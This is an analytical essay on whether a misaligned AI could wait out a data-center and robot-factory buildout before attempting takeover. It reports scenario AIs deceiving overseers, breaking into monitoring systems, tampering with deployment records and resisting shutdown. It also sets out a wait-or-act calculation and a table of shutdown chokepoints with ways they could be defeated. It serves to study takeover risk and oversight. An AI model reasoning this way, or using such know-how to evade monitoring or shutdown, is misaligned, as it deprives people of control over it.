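The construction needs very little deceit. Even the persuasion is ordinary lobbying, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The AIs lie mostly about what they want, what their successors want and whether the monitoring works. Shulman's version is similar, since his AIs can wait safely only after they have broken into the computers that monitor them.

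*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control, before anyone has built a special economic zone for robot factories. That timing is awkward for the argument that the buildout closes the window for intervention. People still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power at that point, but they lose their chance because the officials who could order a shutdown have come to trust Agent-5 and depend on it. The factories later make it safe for the AI to get rid of people. In the other ending, OpenBrain responds to the same early warnings by investigating Agent-4 and shutting it down.

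The factories' pace is also hard to believe without superintelligence. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 22 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a million superintelligences could convert industry about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière, who assumed human engineers, thought it clearly possible to produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If their figure is closer to the truth, an AI following this plan would have to keep up its pretense for several more years.

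### How the authors have changed their dates

The scenario's authors never expected all of this to happen on schedule. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Those dates first moved later, then earlier again. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the authors' research group, the AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, while Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

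In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), with all of them now expecting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. The scenario puts its arrival in August 2027. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI's contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

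Data center construction is also roughly on the scenario's schedule, which had AI using 38 GW of power worldwide by late 2026. If the sites that Epoch AI tracks hold about half of the world's AI computing capacity, the total in late November was a little over 30 GW, not counting cooling. However, the revised dates are for AI research and office work. They bring the scenario's robots closer only if better AI can speed up factories as much as the scenario assumes.

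### Why the boom reveals nothing about intent

Customer demand and rivalry between companies are enough to explain the boom of 2024–2026. It would look the same whether every AI system in the data centers was loyal or one was secretly hostile and content to wait, so it isn't evidence for or against an AI plot to take over. Evidence about intent has to come from something that would differ between the two cases, such as the noise test that exposed Agent-4.

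### Acting now or waiting

Agent-4 and its successors wait because they expect their position to improve. An AI considering a takeover would face the same kind of choice as one deciding whether it could rebuild industry after people were gone. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now and q its chance if it acts later. Let r be the chance that people catch, retrain or replace it in the meantime. If the AI cares only about succeeding eventually, waiting is better when

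(1 − r) × q > p

Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now (p = 0.1) and a 30 percent chance once people have built more robots and power plants (q = 0.3).

| Chance that people stop it first (r) | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Act now |

The two choices are equally good when r = 1 − p/q, which is two thirds in this example. So this AI would wait even if people were more likely than not to stop it before it was ready.

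The monthly risk an AI could accept also depends on how long construction takes. Over five years, a total risk of two thirds works out to about 1.8 percent a month. Over two years, the AI could accept about 4.5 percent a month and still prefer to wait. Faster construction therefore makes waiting worthwhile for an AI under closer scrutiny, even if the finished factories are the same.

An AI that can act at any time should wait another month if the proportional increase in its chance of success outweighs the risk of being caught that month. Suppose its chance would rise from 20 to 21 percent. It should wait if the risk of discovery is below about 4.8 percent, because 0.952 × 21 is roughly 20. Consensus-1 waits so long because it has no rival and controls its own monitors, so its risk is close to zero and even a tiny improvement is worth waiting for. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that Agent-5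 cares much more about reliability than speed. It hopes to use resources across space, and a delay of a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of them.

The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, although an AI might mind retraining less than deletion. It also ignores impatience, which would make later success worth less. The AI would have to guess p, q and r, and if people tested it constantly, it might not be able to tell a real opportunity from a test. The calculation also assumes that the AI acts at a particular moment, although people might instead lose control gradually, without any AI attacking them.

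It also treats people's behavior as fixed. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people can trust the AI or strike first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting, no peaceful outcome is stable. An AI that expects people to strike soon has more reason to fight now. Closer monitoring could therefore push an AI to attempt a takeover early, although that attempt would be less likely to succeed than one it had years to prepare.

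### What else the AI might want

The largest omission is that the AI might do better by never attempting a takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that whether an AI would try to take power depends on how its options compare overall, not only on whether power would help it reach some goal. That comparison depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed, what success and failure would each bring, what the AI would have to do along the way, and how good its best alternative to going rogue is. It also depends on the AI's other motives. An AI with a strong aversion to lying, for instance, might reject a plan that required it to lie for years, even if the plan would probably work.

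Suppose full control of the world is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and permanent cooperation is worth 0.2. In the example above, acting now is worth 0.1 and waiting to attack is worth 0.15 at best, so the AI should cooperate. If q rose to 0.6 while r stayed at 0.5, waiting to attack would be worth 0.3, which is more than cooperation is worth.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to attempt a takeover becomes much more complicated. The buildout could make a takeover easier without changing what any AI wants. An AI that already ran robot factories would have a better chance of success and would need to steal and lie less. But the factories might also make it more attractive not to take over, since an AI trusted to run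 them might already have much of what it wanted.

### Models that don't last and rivals that might win

Power plants and factories take years to build, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and was using the much stronger Mythos Preview internally by late February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. If a company changed its main model twice a year, the goals of an AI with a five-year plan would have to survive ten changes. Suppose a takeover attempt had a 10 percent chance of succeeding now and a 30 percent chance in five years if the AI's goals survived. Waiting would then make sense only if each change had at least about a 90 percent chance of preserving those goals.

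Agent-4 gets around this by designing its own successor, with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. A less capable AI might be unable to do that, or might never get the job. It could hope that the next model would share its goals because the same company had trained both in similar ways. Otherwise it would have to act early or give up. If it acted with a 10 percent chance of success, it would usually fail, and people would probably notice many of the failures. Frequent replacement could therefore produce the warnings that, according to step 4, will not come. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that today's models could carry out such a plan, though it weakens as companies let AI do more of the training of new AI.

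Waiting also does an AI little good if another AI gets the robots. Several competing companies own the data centers, and most humanoid robots come from China. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different scenario, in which two American competitors are each only a month behind OpenBrain. If three equally strong AIs each expected a third of the final prize, the value of waiting in the first example would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from acting now. The rivals would also make an early attempt harder, so p would probably fall. One AI might report another to people.

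In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs solve this problem by jointly designing a successor that serves both and letting it replace them. Each side has to check that the other actually switches, but neither has to trust the other's promises, because the new AI will enforce the deal. Such a deal needs a reliable way to give an AI particular goals, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as impossible today. Without one, rival AIs might have good reason to fear each other more than they fear people.

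### Why an AI might prefer to trade

If an AI becomes strong enough to take whatever it wants, whether it takes everything depends partly on how much it wants. Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a world where the strong can seize resources from the weak. In that world, an AI stronger than every human ends up with everything if it always benefits from having more, but stops when it has enough if its wants are limited. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, gave another reason to worry less about takeover: an AI would have to weigh the drawbacks of seizing the world by violence against what it could gain lawfully.

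The economist Henry Thompson makes the most detailed case for trade in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His example is a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can buy it or steal it. The AI buys the zinc if people can punish theft, perhaps by limiting its electricity or computing power, and if they lose less by punishing the theft than they lose from the theft itself.

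Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only part of their zinc to keep them from leaving. If they have nowhere to go, it can still do better by taxing them every year than by taking everything once, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything this year, s what it gets each year after that, and T what it could collect in tax every year. Let δ be the value it places on something next year compared with the same thing now. The AI taxes people instead of robbing them if

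δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of 100 for S, 10 for s and 40 for T, δ has to be at least 60 ÷ 90, or two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to rob people.

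Even an AI with only one opportunity to steal might not take everything. If people produce only enough to live on, it has little to steal and may do better by paying them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who cannot punish it and have nowhere to go.

An AI that still depended on human workers would have strong reasons to treat them well enough to keep them productive. But this protects people only while the AI wants what they make, and robots could end that need. If an AI's own machines could get more from people's land each year than it could collect from them in tax, it would prefer to take the land, however patient it was. A patient AI would also stop waiting at this stage, so people could infer little from its earlier good behavior about what it would do next.

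Thompson treats a self-sufficient AI as a separate case. He argues that such an AI would have little reason to steal goods from people but might harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals, much as a factory pollutes a river. People might then be able to pay it to do less harm, if they had something it wanted and both sides could easily define and enforce the deal. In the race ending, old equipment for scrap is one of the few goods that people can still sell to the robot economy.

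## Could people still halt the buildout or switch it off?

Thompson's AI trades with people only while they can punish it for stealing, for example by limiting its electricity. At the end of 2026 people could punish an AI this way at any large data center, because they owned the sites, worked in them and controlled the supply of power and chips. Step 3 of the buildout argument is that AI will come to operate enough of the physical base. That had hardly begun at these data centers, since few operators would yet trust an AI to reconfigure their electrical and mechanical equipment.

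The strong conclusion is that people will lose the ability to halt the buildout or switch it off before they have a reason to do either. To prevent that, they would have to remain able and willing to switch off existing sites, or stop companies from building more.

### Who could stop a data center

Several companies usually share control of a large data center, as Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI do in Abilene, and others supply its gas and grid connection. Most of them could stop the computers or cut off something they need, and a government could order them to. An AI can't legally own a data center, so even a rich AI would need a person or company to hold the property for it.

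| Who | What they could do | How soon the computers would stop | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Shut down the machines remotely | Minutes | An AI that had broken into the control software |
| Staff on site | Cut the power by hand | Minutes | Bribes, threats or false instructions |
| Electric utility | Disconnect the site | When backup fuel runs out, often after a day or more | A private power plant |
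| Gas supplier | Close the pipeline | Soon afterward | A grid connection or stored fuel |
| Chip makers | Stop deliveries | Years | A large stock of working chips |

Colossus 2 could run without the utility but not without its gas supplier, whereas most other sites need the utility and could run without a gas supplier. Anyone trying to shut down many sites would therefore need several of these methods.

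The largest sites are easy to find, but closing only those would leave most of the world's AI computing capacity running. Few people work at each site. Anthropic (2025) expected its $50 billion program of data centers in Texas, New York and elsewhere to create about 800 permanent jobs. With so few staff, a government would not have to persuade many people to shut a site down, nor would an AI have to bribe or frighten many to keep it running.

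Authorities have already acted quickly against individual models. According to Binder, the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The breach was part of an AI's autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This is the closest example of people stopping something because an AI had acted outside their control, but Altman mentioned only a pause in training, not the closure of a data center.

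### What a shutdown would cost

In the third quarter of 2026 the three largest cloud services took in about $1.2 billion a day. Their customers would lose more than that if the services stopped, because banks, shops and hospitals run on the same computers as AI models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that financial firms increasingly rely on the same technologies and providers, so a fault in one place can disrupt many of them.

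A shutdown is worth ordering if

chance that the AI is dangerous × loss it would cause > cost of the shutdown

If a shutdown would cost $100 billion and a takeover would cost at least a year of the world's output, which is over $100 trillion, then even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a takeover would justify the shutdown. An owner may still refuse, because it would immediately bear much of the cost of a shutdown, while the loss from a takeover would fall on everyone and might never happen. As more businesses come to rely on AI, a shutdown will cost more and the owner will want stronger evidence before agreeing to one.

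A company loses less if it withdraws one model and leaves the rest of the site running. To do that, it must know which model is dangerous and have accurate records of where that model is running. If the AI has tampered with the records, as the AIs do in Shulman's scenario, only cutting the power would be reliable.

### Losing control without a plot

An AI would not need to resist a shutdown if nobody who could order one wanted to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society in this way even if no AI schemed against them.

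One argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Voters and shoppers influence these systems on purpose. Workers also influence them without trying, because an economy that failed to support its workers would eventually collapse. Labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent.

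If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, a firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Less money would go to workers, so their choices as consumers would matter less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens, and those companies could use their profits to influence the rules. People might try to protect their incomes through politics, but by then their political influence would be shrinking too. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", comparing the result to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their people.

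Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people stop training for a job when they expect machines to take it over, so human skills may fade before the machines are ready. A government that wanted to run its power grid without AI might find that too few people still knew how.

This is a different route to the strong conclusion. People would still own the data centers and could still cut the power, but they would depend on AI too much to do it. This could happen without anyone missing a warning, because each step would happen openly and somebody would profit from it. Safety tests on individual models would not help much, since every model might be doing what its owner asked.

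So far the boom has had the opposite effect on the trades that keep data centers running, because companies are competing for electricians and training more of them. The mechanism depends on machines that can replace workers, so for now it applies better to office work than to these trades.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a more general criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), pointing out that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although new technologies have often provoked strikes, new laws and political movements. People also react to what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expected AI to take away their influence might fight it long before that happened.

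Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and work together to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and weaken the opposition there. Jedlička shows that leaving out this opposition makes the scenario less believable, but not that the opposition would win. In 2026 AI had opponents, nervous investors and a few cautious companies, and their effect on construction gives some idea of how strong this opposing feedback is.

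### Investors

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent on November 5 alone, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), which did not list an AI takeover among their worries.

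A fall in share prices does little to stop a company that builds with its own cash, but the major AI infrastructure companies no longer generate enough cash to cover their spending. The credit rating agency Moody's expects the five largest American hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The six companies generated $644 billion after paying dividends in the twelve months to June, which would leave about a fifth of the spending to be covered by borrowing or savings.

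The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

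The Bank's report called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's contracts show how one company's financial trouble could spread to others. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company rushed to sign up suppliers when demand for Claude surprised it. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that its commitments for computing and infrastructure now total $900.9 billion, about half of it due before 2030. Suppliers can use such commitments to order chips and borrow money. If Anthropic could not pay, they might have to cancel construction, and their lenders would lose money too.

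By early December this had not happened. Moody's expected the six companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, and it issued that forecast after most of the fall in share prices. A crash could still come, but earlier ones suggest that construction would take time to slow. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but spending on new lines peaked in 1847, because companies kept building the lines they had started. They never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. Even so, Britain had roughly 6,000 miles of railway in 1850, up from about 2,400 in 1845.

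The telecom bust of 2001–2002 also left working assets behind. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with more than $20 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean investor later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. The cables still worked, and cheap capacity from the boom later carried video and other internet traffic.

If the AI industry crashed, its buildings, substations and turbines could still last for decades. The chips would not last that long, but many would keep working for years after their owners failed. New owners could run them cheaply because they would not have to earn back the original cost. A misaligned AI could use a front company to buy the kind of "headquarters" Karnofsky describes at a discount, and a bankruptcy sale would make the purchase look ordinary.

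A crash would set back robot development more than it would reduce the number of existing data centers. Most humanoid makers depend on investors, and few have factory customers who could keep them going. Losing several years of robot development would lengthen the intervention window, even if every data center survived under a new owner.

### Politics

Local opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion, according to the research project Data Center Watch. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center known as Project Blue after residents objected to how much water and electricity it would use. The same month, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. That October, Microsoft dropped its plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin,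 after neighbors protested.

These opponents mostly cited electric bills, water, noise and farmland. Their victories tended to move projects rather than end them. Project Blue's developer kept its site outside the city and made new plans to get power there. Microsoft said it would look for another site in the same part of Wisconsin. Hyperscaler spending kept rising during these disputes.

National limits have had similar results. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and electricity, and approved only a few when it resumed in 2022. Many developers went to nearby Johor, Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, and in 2025 the regulator agreed to new connections if the owners supplied generation or batteries to match their demand. This requirement protects the grid, but it also gives data centers more of their own power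 equipment, which an AI would need to run without the public grid.

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties took up these complaints, campaigning on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI had decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI laws had become much more likely. Such laws would still need President Trump's signature. Librarian Capital (2026), in *Moody’s*, advised investors that fears for data centers after the election were "likely overstated".

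In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which addresses AI that people might be unable to control. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. The ban would remove one reason to build data centers, but companies could still build them to run AI that remained legal. In December 2025, Sanders had called for a national moratorium on new data centers, which would limit construction more directly.

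The US government may not need a new law to intervene. The AI Futures Project has argued that the government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, and that this would take little time to set up. In practice, the government has mostly used its power to speed up construction permits instead.

### Companies

Some companies have slowed down because they were worried about their own AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower improvement of AI models and listed losing control of them among the risks. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time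 to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on making models more capable.

Takeover risk was therefore at least part of the reason, which sets this apart from what investors and voters did. The effect was small. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, responded for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the modelled figure is slightly too low. The delay stopped one training run, but researchers kept improving their methods for it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are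 rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company could not use its newest model to help develop the next one. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated the effect on when artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive. Lifland calculated the effect on two milestones that would come before ASI.

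| Measure | Lifland: automated AI research | Lifland: nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| Wait of 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

All these estimates assume that the company waits every time it has a better AI. They come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse.

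None of this affected construction. Three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, Hong reported that Anthropic was spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 GW, more than the whole Abilene site draws. The generators should become available within two years. Investors did not treat the announcement as a threat to growth either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading.

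Anthropic's share-sale filing suggests where a company could slow construction. According to Hong, Anthropic reserves some data centers early because they take long to build, but waits to buy the chips, which cost more, until it knows how many it needs. A company with contracts like these could stop ordering chips and leave a finished building empty. It would still have to pay for the building but would avoid most of the cost of a working site.

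Amodei hopes that slowing AI development could buy an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive. If construction didn't slow too, and the power capacity of the largest AI site kept doubling every ten months, it would be 2.3 times as large after one extra year and more than five times as large after two. Researchers would have longer to make AI safe, but if they failed, the AI would start with a larger physical base, as Yudkowsky and Soares warned about robots.

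A company can also end a voluntary delay whenever it wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set the pace and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier pauses were a good first step but the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

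### Would some country always allow it?

Binder thinks no restriction of this kind could hold forever, because rivals would gain whatever one state or country gave up. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines, and he expects that someone would give in because the temptation would never fade.

Governments have restrained profitable technologies before, with varying success.

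| Technology | Who restrained it | Did others carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | Yes; China is building dozens |
| Genetically modified crops | The European Union allows farmers to grow almost none | Yes; the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow them widely |
| Commercial whaling | A worldwide moratorium since 1986 | Yes, on a small scale, in Norway, Iceland and Japan |
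| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | A 1987 treaty that every UN member has since joined | Hardly; illegal production in China came to light in 2018 and then fell |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | The Netherlands has not let ASML sell them to China | No other company sells them |

Nuclear power and genetically modified crops support Binder's argument, because when some countries refused them, others kept the business. Whaling also supports it, though the exceptions stayed small because few people still wanted whale products. CFCs are the best counterexample. Members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in the gases with countries outside the treaty, and giving up CFCs cost little because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. A country that gave up automated industry would have no substitute for the lost growth and might also fear its neighbors' weapons.

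The lithography machines are a different kind of counterexample, because China never agreed to do without them. Only one company makes them, so the Dutch government, under American pressure, could block their sale to China. China still makes AI chips by older methods and is trying to develop its own machines, but Huawei's site at Horinger has far less computing capacity than the largest American ones. Binder is probably right that some country would want to automate, but whether it could would depend on its suppliers of chips and machine tools.

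Other countries would also have some time to respond. If a country with 1 percent of the world's industrial output automated everything and doubled its output every year, it would take between six and seven years to match the world's present output. During that time its rivals could refuse to sell it parts or threaten it, as governments now do to countries that try to build nuclear weapons. They could do much less if the country that allowed this was the United States or China, which already have the factories.

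The two would therefore have to accept limits themselves before they could impose them on others. They have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Anthropic has suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors could find a gigawatt data center more easily than a mobile missile. Robot factories would be harder to police than data centers because they look much like car factories from outside.
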